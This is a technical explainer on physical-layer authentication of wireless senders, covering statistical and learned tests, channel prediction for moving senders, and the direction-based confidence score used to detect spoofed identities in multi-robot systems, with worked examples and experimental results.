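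The theorem guarantees the best test only for attacks like those in the training data. A classifier trained on forgeries from one side of a room may miss attacks from elsewhere, just as the likelihood ratio test in the power example missed nearly every attack from an unexpected position. An attacker who shapes its signal to imitate the victim's channel would also change the distribution of the measurements. *Comparison of Statistical and Machine Learning Techniques for Physical Layer Authentication* (2020) found that neural networks did best when the attacker's channel had little correlation with the victim's, but that statistical tests did better otherwise. It also found that adding training data from many states of a fading channel did not improve security.

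Ardizzon and Tomasin avoid the need to record an attacker by generating artificial measurements spread evenly over the possible range and training a network to separate them from the genuine ones. Under the earlier theorem's conditions on size, data and training, the network makes the same decisions as the one-sided test. The artificial data has to cover every value that an attack could produce, because the network's behaviour elsewhere is hard to predict. A wider range needs more artificial data and perhaps a larger network. That could be a serious burden for CSI, because the 52 complex gains in an ordinary Wi-Fi packet make 104 numbers, and even a million random points cover a 104-dimensional space very thinly.

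Training can also use generated attacks that get harder as it proceeds. *Physical-Layer Authentication Using Channel State Information and Machine Learning* (2020) describes a generative adversarial network, in which one model produces imitation channels while another learns to tell them from authentic ones. The second model then authenticates messages, so the engineer does not have to measure the receiver's noise to set a threshold.

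One-class training uses only genuine messages. Meng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Machine Learning-based Physical-Layer Authentication in Wireless Communications*, consider methods more practical if they need no attacker fingerprints, but the choice of model matters. Ardizzon and Tomasin prove that one type of support vector machine matches the one-sided test if it has enough data and a suitable measure of similarity. An autoencoder, a network that compresses a measurement and then tries to reconstruct it, generally does not match the test. The receiver rejects messages with a large reconstruction error, but Brighente and colleagues explain that two equally probable measurements can have different errors, since one may lie closer to a value that the network reproduces well. Rarer measurements do have larger errors on average, so an autoencoder can still be useful.

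### A 2026 experiment with Wi-Fi devices

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Driven Learning-Based Physical Layer Authentication for Mobile Wi-Fi Devices*, built a neural network around the formula for the likelihood ratio test. For Gaussian channels, the logarithm of the ratio is a sum of three terms: one depends on the new measurement, one on the previous genuine measurement, and one on both. Each term contains a matrix that depends on how the channel varies. The researchers kept the formula's structure and trained the network to learn the three matrices. Their network had 25,258 parameters, compared with 296,209 in a more conventional network used for comparison. In simulations, where they could calculate the best possible test, their network performed almost as well as that test.

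The experiment used inexpensive Wi-Fi boards at 2.4 GHz in two corridors, an office and an apartment. One person carried the receiver at 0.25 metres per second while the genuine sender and the attacker stood on a desk, 3 to 36 centimetres apart. Training used 4,240 to 5,145 measurements per setting, all from the genuine sender. Pairs of consecutive packets served as examples of the same sender, and pairs of packets 50 apart stood in for different senders. The genuine sender transmitted a packet every hundredth of a second, so the receiver moved about 12.5 centimetres, or one wavelength, between the two packets in each artificial attack pair.

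The researchers tested each attacker distance with 2,000 to 2,800 measurements per setting. They compared methods by the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for a perfect test and 0.5 for random guessing. Their network beat a simple correlation between channels in all four settings and two other neural networks in most of them. This is good evidence that the approach works on cheap hardware, even with an attacker very close to the victim. However, they trained and tested the network separately in each setting, so the results do not show whether it would work in a new building. The attacker also did not try to imitate the genuine sender's channel.

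The receiver in this experiment could compare a new packet with a genuine one from a moment earlier. After a longer gap, a receiver moving relative to the sender would have to predict how the channel had changed.

### From a distance to a score between 0 and 1

To give doubtful messages less weight, a receiver needs a score rather than an accept-or-reject decision. A simple score is the probability, under the chi-square distribution, that a genuine message would have a distance at least as large as the one observed. In the worked example, message 1 has L = 2 and scores 0.92. A message exactly at the threshold scores 0.01, and message 2 scores almost zero.

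The score is calculated only from the behaviour of genuine messages, so a forgery from an attacker with a nearly identical channel would score just as high as a genuine message. A score of 0.92 therefore does not mean a 92% probability that the message is genuine. Genuine messages spread evenly over the whole scale, so half of them score below 0.5.

To obtain the probability that a message is genuine, the receiver needs both the likelihood ratio and the share of messages that are genuine, π:

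P(genuine | x) = πΛ / (πΛ + 1 − π)

Suppose a measurement is ten times as probable for a forged message as for a genuine one, so Λ = 0.1. If half of all messages are forged, the probability that this one is genuine is 0.09. If only one message in a thousand is forged, it is 0.99. Even a perfectly trained network would give 0.09 in both cases if its training data had equal numbers of genuine and forged messages. An engineer who knows the true share of forged messages can correct the output, but the attacker controls that share, so the engineer may not know it.

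A classifier's output can be misleading for other reasons too. Many networks end with a sigmoid, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, but this alone does not make the result a probability. Brighente and colleagues proved that a network approximates the probabilities only under ideal training, and a network trained on limited data can produce scores far too close to 0 or 1. Guo and colleagues train their network to output 1 for consecutive packets and 0 for packets 50 apart. Even with perfect training, its score would be the probability that two measurements came from consecutive packets in that training mix, which may differ from the probability that a message is genuine.

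The area under the ROC curve depends only on how the scores rank the messages, so a high area does not show that the score values themselves are accurate. Squaring every score, for example, would turn 0.9 into 0.81 but leave the curve unchanged.

Calibration means adjusting scores so that about nine in ten messages with a score of 0.9 are genuine. An engineer can set aside labelled messages that played no part in training, group them by score and compare each group's score with its share of genuine messages. A common correction is to fit a logistic curve to these messages:

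score = 1 / (1 + e^{a(L − b)})

Here b is the distance at which the score is 0.5, and a sets how quickly the score falls near that distance. With a = 0.5 and b = 12, for example, message 1 would score 0.99 and a message at the 1% threshold would score 0.08.

The fit holds only in conditions similar to those in which it was made. Guo and colleagues note that even a simple accept-or-reject threshold generally needs retuning when the environment changes. The same should apply to a calibration curve. Fitting a and b also requires examples of forged messages, real or artificial. A receiver that has only genuine messages can calculate how unusual a new message is, but not how likely it is to be forged.

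## Following a legitimate sender that moves

A genuine sender that has moved a few centimetres can fail the comparisons in the previous section, just as an impostor would. The receiver can tell these cases apart in two main ways. It can predict how the genuine channel will change and compare each new message with the prediction, or it can look for signs that messages under one name are coming from two places at once.

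### How motion hides an impostor

Guo, Zhang and Hong (2025), in *Practical Physical Layer Authentication for Mobile Scenarios*, use a standard model of indoor Wi-Fi in which the correlation between two measurements of a moving sender's channel is

R = e^{−2πvΔt/(3λ)}

Here v is the sender's speed, Δt the time between the measurements and λ the wavelength. A correlation of 1 means the channel has not changed, and 0 means the two measurements are unrelated. At 2.4 GHz and walking pace, the correlation is 0.95 after 3 milliseconds, 0.60 after 30 and 0.19 after 100 milliseconds.

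The correlation depends only on vΔt, the distance moved, and the researchers apply the same formula to the distance between two transmitters. The channel of an attacker 3 centimetres from the genuine sender is therefore as similar to the sender's channel as the sender's own channel would be after it moved 3 centimetres. If the sender is also moving, the two correlations multiply. After 30 milliseconds, the old reference has a correlation of 0.60 with the genuine sender's channel and 0.37 with the attacker's. After 100 milliseconds, the correlations are 0.19 and 0.11, a gap that noise can easily hide.

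The simplest remedy is to replace the reference after every accepted message. *Supervised Learning for Physical Layer based Message Authentication in URLLC scenarios* (2019) advises doing this within the coherence time. Guo, Zhang and Hong trained a neural network only on simulated channels to compare each Wi-Fi packet with the previous one, then tested it in the same corridors, office and apartment as the 2026 experiment described earlier. It did about as well as networks trained on measurements from the same setting, which is encouraging for use in new buildings. But in simulations at 1 metre per second, its accuracy fell as the interval between packets grew from 3 to 27 milliseconds.

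### Predicting the next channel with a Kalman filter

A Kalman filter tracks a changing quantity from noisy measurements. Zhang and colleagues describe it as the most popular statistical method for authenticating a sender whose channel varies. The receiver keeps an estimate of the channel and a variance that expresses how uncertain the estimate is. For each new message, it takes four steps:

1. It predicts the channel by applying a model of how channels change to its latest estimate. It also increases the variance to allow for changes that the model cannot foresee.
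2. It subtracts the prediction from the new measurement to get the prediction error.
3. It divides the squared error by the variance expected for a genuine message. The result is the score, and a high score suggests a forgery.
4. If the score is below a threshold, it accepts the message and moves its estimate towards the measurement. Otherwise, it rejects the message.

For a single number, the prediction and the score are:

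z⁻ = az and P⁻ = a²P + Q

score = (x − z⁻)² / (P⁻ + σ²)

- z and P are the latest estimate and its variance, and z⁻ and P⁻ are their predicted values.
- a is the correlation between one message and the next.
- Q is the variance of the unforeseen change.
- x is the new measurement and σ² the variance of its noise.

After accepting a message, the receiver adds a fraction P⁻/(P⁻ + σ²) of the prediction error to z⁻. A noisy measurement therefore changes the estimate less than a precise one.

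Suppose the tracked number is the real part of one subcarrier's gain, which varies around zero with a variance of 1. Messages arrive every 3 milliseconds from a sender at walking pace, so a is 0.95 and Q is 1 − a², or 0.0975. The latest estimate is 0.8, and both its variance and the noise variance are 0.01. The receiver predicts 0.76, with an error variance of 0.117. A measurement of 0.9 scores 0.17, while −0.5 scores 13.6. The threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate is 6.6, so the receiver accepts the first and rejects the second.

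If the next message arrives 30 milliseconds after the last genuine one, the prediction shrinks to 0.48 and the expected variance grows to 0.66. The measurement of −0.5 now scores only 1.5, so the receiver accepts it. Because this model predicts only that the channel drifts back towards its average, the receiver has hardly any basis for rejecting a message after a long gap.

In *Spoofing attack detection in dynamic channels with imperfect CSI*, Li and Sezgin (2021) applied the filter to simulated Wi-Fi channels with 114 measured subcarriers and estimated the phase errors that vary from packet to packet. They set the threshold from a chi-square distribution, as in the test with a fixed reference. The filter caught more attacks than two learned classifiers and a comparison of amplitudes with the previous packet, especially when the signal was weak. Faster channel variation made the learned classifiers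 worse because their training data went out of date. But the amplitude comparison handled the faster variation about as well as the filter, so much of the filter's advantage probably came from suppressing noise.

A Kalman filter needs a model of how the channel changes, and Zhang and colleagues note that such a model is often hard to obtain. Some researchers therefore replace the filter with a neural network that learns from past measurements. Cheng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *APEG*, predict a device's channel from the current channel of a trusted neighbour, so the receiver does not need a recent message from the device itself. In their simulations, however, both devices stood still while their surroundings changed. Their receiver also ranks the messages and accepts a fixed share of them, which requires knowing what proportion is forged.

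### Forged packets in the predictor

When a receiver updates its prediction with accepted messages, accepting a forgery moves the next prediction towards the attacker's channel, so later forgeries fit better and genuine messages fit worse. In the worked example, accepting −0.5 after the long gap moves the estimate to about −0.5. A genuine measurement of 0.9 in the next message would then score about 16, and the receiver would reject it. Li and Sezgin updated their filter only with genuine channels, so their error rates don't include this effect.

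An attacker can also cause such errors deliberately. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) describes how an attacker can submit a series of points that each pass the test and pull the stored average a little further towards a chosen target. *SATversary* (2025) reports a successful attack of this kind on a system that identifies satellite transmitters by their hardware fingerprints. To do the same with channel fingerprints, an attacker would have to partly control its channel, or start very close to the genuine sender and move away gradually.

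Even if the receiver rejects every packet in a run of forgeries, its reference may be too old to match the genuine sender's next packet, because the sender has kept moving. At walking pace, with one packet every 3 milliseconds, the correlation formula gives 0.82 between the genuine packets on either side of three forged ones, and 0.58 with ten forged packets between them.

Guo, Zhang and Hong (2026), in *Channel Prediction-Based Physical Layer Authentication under Consecutive Spoofing Attacks*, try to bridge this gap with a Transformer, a type of neural network that can relate distant parts of a sequence. It uses the last 20 channel measurements to predict the next five. The receiver correlates each arriving packet's measured channel with the corresponding prediction and accepts the packet if the correlation is high enough. After accepting a packet, it adds the measured channel to the Transformer's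 input and immediately makes new predictions. If it rejects the packet, it adds the predicted channel instead.

This rule keeps rejected forgeries out of the predictor, but a forgery that passes the test still gets in. The receiver must also assume that the first 20 packets are genuine. During a long attack, it has to base new predictions on earlier ones, so errors build up. These errors grew fastest when the network predicted one packet at a time. The researchers found that predicting five at a time was a good compromise between limiting the build-up and keeping each prediction accurate.

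They tested the method in simulation with an attacker 24 centimetres from a sender moving at 1 metre per second. A sequence counted as correct only if the receiver judged every packet correctly. Comparing packets with the last accepted one worked well for one to three forged packets, but its accuracy fell rapidly with more. The prediction method's accuracy fell much less. Packets were always 3 milliseconds apart in both training and testing, but real traffic is less regular. The new method has not been tested on real equipment, a shortcoming the same three researchers had criticised in earlier prediction methods in their 2025 paper.

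### Looking for two places at once

*Spoofing Attack Detection in the Physical Layer with Robustness to User Movement* (Romero, Ha and Gerstoft, 2023) uses the order in which locations appear. Frames (transmitted packets) that arrive from places A, B, C and D in turn probably come from one sender that has moved, while frames that arrive from A, B, A and B probably come from two senders transmitting at the same time. This works only if frames arrive quickly compared with the motion, because a sender that could cross the room between frames might produce either pattern.

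Romero and colleagues use received power at several receivers to judge whether two frames came from the same place. Their method does not estimate the sender's position, because multipath makes power a poor guide to it. Ha and Romero (2024), in *Spoofing Detection in the Physical Layer with Graph Neural Networks*, show measurements along a line where two nearby points differ by about 24 dB, while two points almost five times as far apart differ by less than 5 dB. The researchers train a neural network, called a position-change detector, on pairs of frames from the same location and pairs from different ones. The training data is easy to collect because nobody has to record where the locations are.

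The receiver applies the detector to every pair of frames and draws a graph with one node per frame. It links two frames if the detector classifies them as coming from the same place. If the detector were always right, the graph would split into separate groups, with every frame linked to all the others in its group. But the detector may match frame 1 with frame 2 and frame 2 with frame 3, but not frame 1 with frame 3. The receiver therefore uses community detection, which looks for groups with many links inside them and few to other groups. It numbers each group as a region and represents the frames, in order of arrival, as a sequence of region numbers.

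Someone walking through a room mostly enters new regions, while two stationary senders keep returning the sequence to old ones. The test statistic adds up these returns and gives more weight to quick ones:

T = w₃ + w₄ + … + w_{J−1}

J is the number of frames, which are numbered from 0. The weight w_j is 0 if frame j is in a new region or in the same region as the frame before it. Otherwise, it is 1 divided by the number of distinct regions visited since the previous frame in that region. The receiver reports an attack if T exceeds a threshold.

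The first two rows below show the basic contrast, and the others show harder cases.

| Senders | Region sequence | Non-zero weights | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| One moving | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 | none | 0 |
| Two stationary | 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| One that turns round | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/3 | 1.83 |
| Attacker takes over after the victim stops | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 | none | 0 |

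In the second row, the sequence returns to region 2 at frame 4, to region 1 at frame 5 and to region 2 at frame 6. Each return adds 1 because the sequence has visited only one other region in between. The sum doesn't include the return at frame 2 because it comes too early.

A genuine sender that turns round also raises the statistic, though less than two stationary senders do here. The last row is more worrying, because an attacker that waits for its victim to stop transmitting produces no returns. The method detects two senders using the same name at the same time, and it needs several frames from both. A high T shows that an attack is under way, but the receiver still has to work out which frames are forged.

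Romero and colleagues tested the method on recordings from 52 indoor locations at the University of California, San Diego. Four receivers, each with four antennas, gave a total of 16 power readings per frame. The researchers assembled the recordings into sequences that imitated one or two people moving in straight lines, and the method detected most attacks with few false alarms. Detection improved with speed at first, because faster motion made the regions smaller and easier to separate, but it fell abruptly above a critical speed that depended on the frame rate. The simulated users never turned round, so the false-alarm rates do not cover that case.

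Ha and Romero kept the position-change detector and the graph but replaced community detection and the statistic with a graph neural network, which learns to classify the whole graph as showing an attack or normal use. They tested it with measurements from five access points and 648 locations on one floor. At every false-alarm rate, it detected more attacks than four methods that count clusters of readings. They did not compare it with the 2023 statistic, so it is unknown whether it outperforms that method.

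### Smoothing and learned decisions

In *Smoothing and Learning for Movement-Robust RSS-Based Spoofing Detection*, Mir (2026) reused the San Diego recordings and changed two parts of the 2023 method. The first change was to smooth the position-change detector's scores over time. A sender usually transmits many frames in a row, so a score that disagrees with its neighbours is probably an error. Averaging each score with those around it, with the nearest counting most, raised the detector's accuracy from 0.870 to 0.921 with 10 training locations and from 0.905 to 0.925 with 40. Smoothing could therefore reduce the number of places an engineer has to measure in a new building. However, the gain depends on how strongly consecutive scores are related in the test data, and Mir recommends checking it on continuous recordings.

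The second change replaces the threshold on T with a classifier. Its inputs are T divided by the sequence length and five other features of the region sequence, such as how often the region changes and how long the sequence stays in one region. The best of six classifiers reached an accuracy of 0.949 on 1,679 test sequences, but its results varied widely between scenarios:

| Scenario | Test sequences | Classified correctly |
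|---|---|---|
| One stationary sender | 314 | 100.0% |
| One moving sender | 640 | 94.8% |
| Attack, both senders stationary | 343 | 100.0% |
| Attack, one stationary and one moving | 304 | 91.4% |
| Attack, both senders moving | 78 | 65.4% |

The classifier missed 34.6% of the attacks in which both transmitters moved, because their region sequences drift forwards with small steps back, much like those of a single walker. Only 78 of the 725 attack sequences were of this kind, so the classifier missed just 7% of attacks overall. It would miss about 14% if the three kinds were equally common. For a team of moving robots, attacks in which both transmitters move may well be the most common kind, as well as the hardest to detect. Mir suggests that separating two moving senders may require the power readings themselves or CSI.

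All the sequences are synthetic and based on measurements from one building. Mir did not run the original fixed threshold on the same sequences, so how much the classifier improves on it is unknown. The improvement may be small, since T divided by the sequence length was by far the most informative of the six features, with a 0.75 correlation to whether a sequence contained an attack.

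## From directional signal profiles to a confidence score

If a robot 5 metres away moves 10 centimetres sideways, its direction from the receiver changes by only about 1 degree, but its channel gains can change completely. Direction is therefore a more stable fingerprint for a moving sender than the gains are. A receiver can also compare the direction with the position the robot reports.

An antenna array finds a signal's direction from the phase differences between its antennas. In *SecureArray*, Xiong and Jamieson (2013) used Wi-Fi access points with several fixed antennas to record the directions from which each client's signals arrived. Their detection rate stayed high even when the attacker was 5 centimetres from the genuine client. But *Crowd Vetting* (2020) describes such arrays as too bulky for mobile robots. Gil and colleagues' 2015 robot system needs only two antennas because the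 robot turns on the spot and measures the signal at many orientations.

The system has two groups of robots, clients and servers. Clients broadcast their positions, and servers use them to provide a service such as delivery. All the servers are honest, but some clients may be malicious. A malicious client has one Wi-Fi antenna and can move, change its transmission power for every packet and use any number of names. The servers give each name a confidence score, α, between 0 and 1.

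### Two antennas on a turning robot

Suppose a signal arrives along a single path from direction φ, level with the robot. If the line through the two antennas points in direction B, the signal travels r cos(φ − B) farther to one antenna than to the other, where r is the distance between them. The phases at the two antennas therefore differ by

Ψ = (2πr/λ) cos(φ − B)

where λ is the wavelength. In the trials, r was 20 centimetres and λ was 5.4 centimetres. As the robot turned, the phase difference swung between plus and minus 3.7 full cycles.

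A receiver cannot count whole cycles, so a single reading fits about fifteen directions. But each direction produces a different sequence of phases over a full turn, so only one direction fits the readings from many orientations. This technique is called synthetic aperture radar (SAR), because moving a few antennas replaces a large array. The receiver can measure every client in range in a single turn if each client sends enough packets in that time.

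The server uses the ratio of the two antennas' channels, h₁/h₂. If the sender multiplies its amplitude by χ, the ratio becomes χh₁/χh₂, which equals h₁/h₂, so changing the transmit power has no effect. Unlike a power difference between two receivers, the ratio keeps the phase difference, and both antennas fit on one robot. Because the antennas share a Wi-Fi card, the ratio also cancels the unknown phase that the card's oscillator adds to each packet.

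The transmit power cancels for any number of signal paths, but the ratio gives the exact direction only when there is one path. With reflections, each channel is a sum over several paths, and dividing one sum by another does not give a sum with one term per path, so the measured directions may be slightly wrong. These errors should matter less for comparing two names than for checking a reported position, because names that share a transmitter should have the same errors.

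Gil and colleagues suggest that other movements, such as flying in a straight line, could replace the turn. *Multi Agent Decision Making and Optimization using Communication as a Sensor* describes a similar method that uses off-the-shelf Wi-Fi modules and lets robots find each other's directions from packets they already exchange.

### From phases to a directional profile

To separate signals that arrive along several paths, the server uses MUSIC, a standard algorithm for finding directions:

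1. It collects M channel ratios during the turn, one per packet, and arranges the products of all pairs of ratios in a matrix.
2. It calculates the matrix's eigenvectors, which are the independent patterns that make up the readings. It attributes the k strongest to the signal's k paths and the rest to noise.
3. For each possible direction, it calculates the M phase differences that a signal from there would have produced, given the robot's orientation at each packet.
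4. It measures how much of this predicted pattern lies along the noise patterns. The smaller this part is, the higher the profile at that direction.

In symbols, the profile is

F(φ, θ) = 1 / ‖E†a(φ, θ)‖²

- φ is the azimuth, the horizontal direction, and θ is the polar angle, measured from the vertical.
- a(φ, θ) is the predicted pattern. Its phases come from the formula for Ψ, with an extra factor for the polar angle and the robot's tilt.
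- E contains the noise eigenvectors, and † marks the conjugate transpose.

The predicted pattern for a true direction has almost no component along the noise patterns, so F has a sharp peak in that direction. In an example from Gil and colleagues, a client's direct signal passes through an obstacle and arrives from 40°, while a reflection off a wall arrives from 60°, so the profile has a peak at each angle. Strictly, the height of a MUSIC peak shows how well a direction fits the readings, although Gil and colleagues describe F as the power received from each direction. This difference does not affect the confidence score, which uses only the positions of the peaks.

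### How far noise moves a peak

Noise shifts the peaks a little each time, so the server needs to know how large a shift to tolerate. Gil and colleagues model the shifts as Gaussian errors with an average of zero and a variance of

σ² = 9λ² / (8Mπ²r² SNR)

for polar angles between 10° and 80°. SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio as a plain number, so 10 dB is 10, and σ is in radians. Halving the error takes four times as many packets, a signal four times as strong or twice the distance between the antennas.

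The researchers report a standard deviation of 0.7° for their worst case of 20 packets and 10 dB, but the formula gives 0.37° with their stated spacing of 20 centimetres. Halving the spacing gives 0.74°, so they may have used the radius of the circle that the antennas trace. The examples below use the more cautious 0.7°. Even this may be too low, because the formula comes from the Cramér–Rao bound, the lowest variance that any unbiased estimate can achieve.

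A reported position also contains errors. The 2015 version of the paper puts the combined standard deviation, written σ̂, at about 2°.

### Honesty and similarity

The confidence score relies on a function that is 1 for small angular differences and falls to 0 for large ones:

g(x; σ²) = min(1, (1/σ) e^{−x²/(2σ²)})

This is a Gaussian curve, scaled up and cut off at 1. It stays at 1 until the difference reaches σ√(2 ln(1/σ)), which is 5.2° when σ = 2° (0.035 radians). It then falls steeply, to 0.32 at 6° and 0.06 at 7°.

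The honesty score H_i measures how well the signal's direction matches the position reported under name i. Each server finds the peak closest to the reported direction, and

H_i = product over servers of g(azimuth difference; σ̂²) × g(polar difference; σ̂²)

The similarity score γ_ij measures how closely the profiles of names i and j match:

γ_ij = product over servers and peaks of g(azimuth difference; 2σ²) × g(polar difference; 2σ²)

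The variance doubles because both peaks contain noise. With σ = 0.7°, two peaks count as identical if they are at most 2.8° apart.

As printed, the definition of γ multiplies over every pair of peaks, which cannot be what the researchers intended. Two identical profiles with peaks at 40° and 60° would get a γ of almost zero, because the 40° peak of one would be compared with the 60° peak of the other. Their proof compares k matching peaks, and the definition sorts the peaks by angle, so the sensible reading is to compare the first peak with the first, the second with the second, and so on. They do not explain how to compare profiles with different numbers of peaks.

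The confidence score combines the two:

α_i = H_i × product over j ≠ i of (1 − γ_ij)

A name therefore scores close to 1 only if its signal comes from the reported direction and no other name has the same profile. A name that fails either test scores close to 0.

### An example with three names

Suppose a malicious robot sends messages under its own name and one invented name, and a legitimate client sends messages under a third. A single server measures the signals for all three names. The example ignores polar angles to keep the arithmetic short.

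| Name | Reported direction | Measured peaks | H | Highest γ | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious robot, own name | 40° | 40.3°, 95.2° | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Invented name | 120° | 39.6°, 94.7° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Legitimate client | 76° | 74.2°, 150.4° | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The malicious robot reports its own position truthfully, so its honesty score is 1. But its peaks are within 0.7° of the invented name's peaks, which gives a similarity of 1 and a confidence of 0. The invented name fails the similarity test for the same reason, and it also fails the honesty test because its closest peak is 25° from the reported direction. The legitimate client's reported direction is 1.8° from a peak, well inside the tolerance, and its peaks are more than 30° from the corresponding peaks of the other names.

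If the malicious robot reported a position at 40° for the invented name, the name's honesty score would rise to 1, but its confidence would remain 0 because of the similarity. The robot could pass by using only one name and reporting a position in its true direction but at the wrong distance, because a single server cannot check distance. The server would also accept a position at 95°, the direction of the reflection, because the honesty score uses the peak closest to the reported direction. A server elsewhere would probably detect either false position.

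A threshold of 0.5 would also reject the legitimate client if its reported direction were 6° from its peak, because its score would be 0.32. The score falls from 1 to almost 0 within about 2°, so it often works more like an accept-or-reject decision than a graded measure of trust. It is also not a calibrated probability, because the formula doesn't account for how many clients are malicious.

### The bounds on the average score

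Gil and colleagues also derive bounds on the expected score, its average over noise and random positions. They make three assumptions:

- **A.1:** The signal paths are independent.
- **A.2:** The errors in azimuth and polar angle are independent.
- **A.3:** Clients send enough packets to emulate a large antenna array, in practice 25 to 30 per second.

The theorem also assumes that legitimate clients are at uniformly random locations and that an attacker reports a random position for each invented name. The printed bounds are

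E[α_spoofed] ≤ (κ√(σ̂_φσ̂_θ))^m × (2mkσ_φσ_θ)^s

E[α_legitimate] ≥ 1 − cmσ̂_φσ̂_θ (κ√(2σ_φσ_θ))^{mk}

- m is the number of servers, c the number of clients and s the number of spoofed clients.
- k is the number of signal paths.
- σ_φ and σ_θ are the standard deviations for azimuth and polar angle, in radians, and the versions with hats include errors in reported positions.
- κ is a constant, about 1.03.

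The proof uses two bounds on the average of g. The average is at least 1 − σ if the angular difference comes only from Gaussian noise, and at most √(κσ) if the difference is random over the full circle. A legitimate client's signal differs from its reported direction only by noise, so H is close to 1. Its direction from the server is unrelated to the other clients' directions, so its similarity scores are close to 0. For an invented name, H is close to 0 and the similarity scores are close to 1.

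The sketch of the proof in the paper contains an error in the bound for legitimate clients. With one server, H is the product of an azimuth factor that averages at least 1 − a and a polar factor that averages at least 1 − b, where a and b are the two standard deviations. Multiplying these gives

(1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − a − b + ab ≥ 1 − a − b

The sketch has 1 − ab instead. If both standard deviations are 2°, or 0.035 radians, the correct expression gives a lower bound of 0.93 on the average H, while the sketch's version gives 0.999. The proof also uses a product in place of a sum when it calculates similarity and when it combines similarity with honesty.

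The printed bound is unproved, and it is also false under the paper's own assumptions. For a Gaussian error with σ̂ = 2°, the exact average of g is 0.9955, so the average honesty score with one server is about 0.991. The confidence score cannot exceed the honesty score, so its average is also at most about 0.991. But under the printed bound, with ten clients, one server and one path, a legitimate client's average confidence would be at least 0.9998.

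Redoing these steps with sums gives a bound that does not appear in the paper:

E[α_legitimate] ≥ 1 − m(σ̂_φ + σ̂_θ) − (c − 1)(κ√(2σ_φσ_θ))^{mk}

The first subtracted term allows for errors in matching the reported direction, and the second for the chance that another client has a similar profile. In the case just described, the guarantee falls from 0.9998 to 0.77. With two paths it is 0.93, because two clients are much less likely to match on both peaks.

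Under the corrected bound, adding servers lowers the score guaranteed for a legitimate client, because each server adds another chance that a reported direction will be too far from its peak. The printed version wrongly has the score moving closer to 1 with each extra server. With four servers and two paths, the corrected guarantee is 0.72, but the actual average honesty score would be about 0.96, since 1 − σ is a pessimistic estimate.

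The correction matters less for spoofed clients. With one server, one path and a comparison with one other invented name, the bound rises from about 0.00001 to 0.001. The printed bound also shrinks rapidly as the attacker invents more names, because it treats the comparisons as independent. They aren't fully independent, since they all use the same measured peaks for the name in question.

Both versions depend on attackers reporting random positions. An attacker who reports positions in its true direction gets honesty scores close to 1 for all its names, so only the similarity score can expose it. The corrected bound on its average confidence is then about 0.035, which is still low. But if the attacker uses just one name, there is no similar profile to find, and neither score protects against it.

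The guarantees also apply to average scores, not to each client's score. Even if legitimate clients average 0.93, as many as 15% of them could score below 0.5. *On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust in Resilient Distributed State Estimation* (2020) notes that guarantees based on wireless signals are probabilistic because noise always corrupts the signals. Renganathan, Summers and colleagues later derived worst-case bounds on misclassification from noisy fingerprints in *Spoof Resilient Coordination in Distributed and Robust Robotic Networks* (2021).

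### Detection rates with quadrotors and ground robots

Gil and colleagues built the system with two quadrotors as servers and ten iRobot Create ground robots as clients. Each quadrotor carried two small antennas and an Intel 5300 card, and each ground robot had a single-antenna Wi-Fi card. A motion-capture system tracked positions indoors.

In the detection experiment, one quadrotor measured randomly placed clients in a room with walls and obstacles. Each run had either ten legitimate clients, or nine legitimate clients and an attacker that reported two to nine additional clients. The attacker stood still, moved around or used a different transmit power for each name. Signal-to-noise ratios ranged from 5 to 25 dB. The quadrotor classified every name with a score below 0.5 as spoofed.

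The researchers compared this with a method based on received power alone, which treated two clients as separate only if their readings differed by at least 2 dB. This threshold gave the best results for that method.

| Attacker | Confidence score: detected | Confidence score: false alarms | Power only: detected | Power only: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 96.3% | 3.0% | 81.5% | 9.1% |
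| Moving | 96.3% | 6.1% | 85.2% | 6.1% |
| Varying its power | 100.0% | 3.0% | 74.1% | 27.3% |

The difference is biggest for attackers that vary their power, as expected from the channel ratio. With the power-only method, false alarms tripled compared with a stationary attacker, probably because the attacker's names were spread over a wider range of power, so more of them happened to fall within 2 dB of a legitimate client.

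That baseline used only one receiver. A baseline that compared power differences between several receivers would better test whether direction is worth measuring. The experiment still shows that direction works much better than power when a robot has to judge a sender on its own.

The sample was probably small. The detection rates in the table are all multiples of 1/27 and the false-alarm rates are all multiples of 1/33, which suggests 27 spoofed identities and 33 legitimate clients for each type of attack. If so, detection rates of 96.3% and 100% differ by one spoofed identity, and false-alarm rates of 3.0% and 6.1% differ by one legitimate client. A 95% confidence interval for the 96.3% detection rate would be about 81% to almost 100%. The true uncertainty may be larger, because several identities came from the same attacker in the same position.

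A false alarm rate of 6.1% could matter for a small team, because a server with nine legitimate clients would wrongly reject one about every other time it classified them. Using α as a weight instead of rejecting clients would make such errors less harmful.

### A legitimate client in line with an attacker

If no reflections reach the server, each profile has only one peak, so a legitimate client in the same direction as an attacker has the same profile. Gil and colleagues tested this case in an anechoic chamber, a room whose radio-absorbing walls weakened reflections by about 60 dB. They placed the server 12 metres from a legitimate client and an attacker, and increased the angle between the two clients from 0° to 20°.

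When the clients were in line, the legitimate one scored far below 1 because its profile was practically identical to the attacker's. Its score was close to 1 once they were 3° apart, and indistinguishable from 1 beyond 10°. The formula for γ predicts a similar change. With σ = 0.7°, the similarity of two single peaks stays at 1 up to a separation of 2.8° and falls to 0.02 at 4°. At 12 metres, 3° is about 63 centimetres, so two robots closer together than that could be mistaken for one.

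Reflections can distinguish clients that are in line with the server. Suppose one client is 5 metres from the server and another is 8 metres away in the same direction, with a long wall parallel to that line and 3 metres from it. The direct signals arrive from the same direction, but the nearer client's reflection arrives 50° from that direction and the farther client's arrives 37° from it. The second peaks in their profiles are therefore 13° apart, which makes the similarity practically zero.

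The researchers tested this by adding a small metal reflector to the chamber, several metres from the server and the clients. Although the clients were still in line, their scores were clearly further apart and varied less. In an ordinary room, the server could tell the legitimate client from the attacker even at 0°.

On open ground, an attacker could line up with a legitimate client to lower that client's score. A second server could prevent this if the two clients' signals reached it from different directions. The similarity score multiplies the results from all the servers, so one clear difference can bring it close to zero. The tests with aligned clients used only one server.

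## Changing the channel on purpose to test a sender

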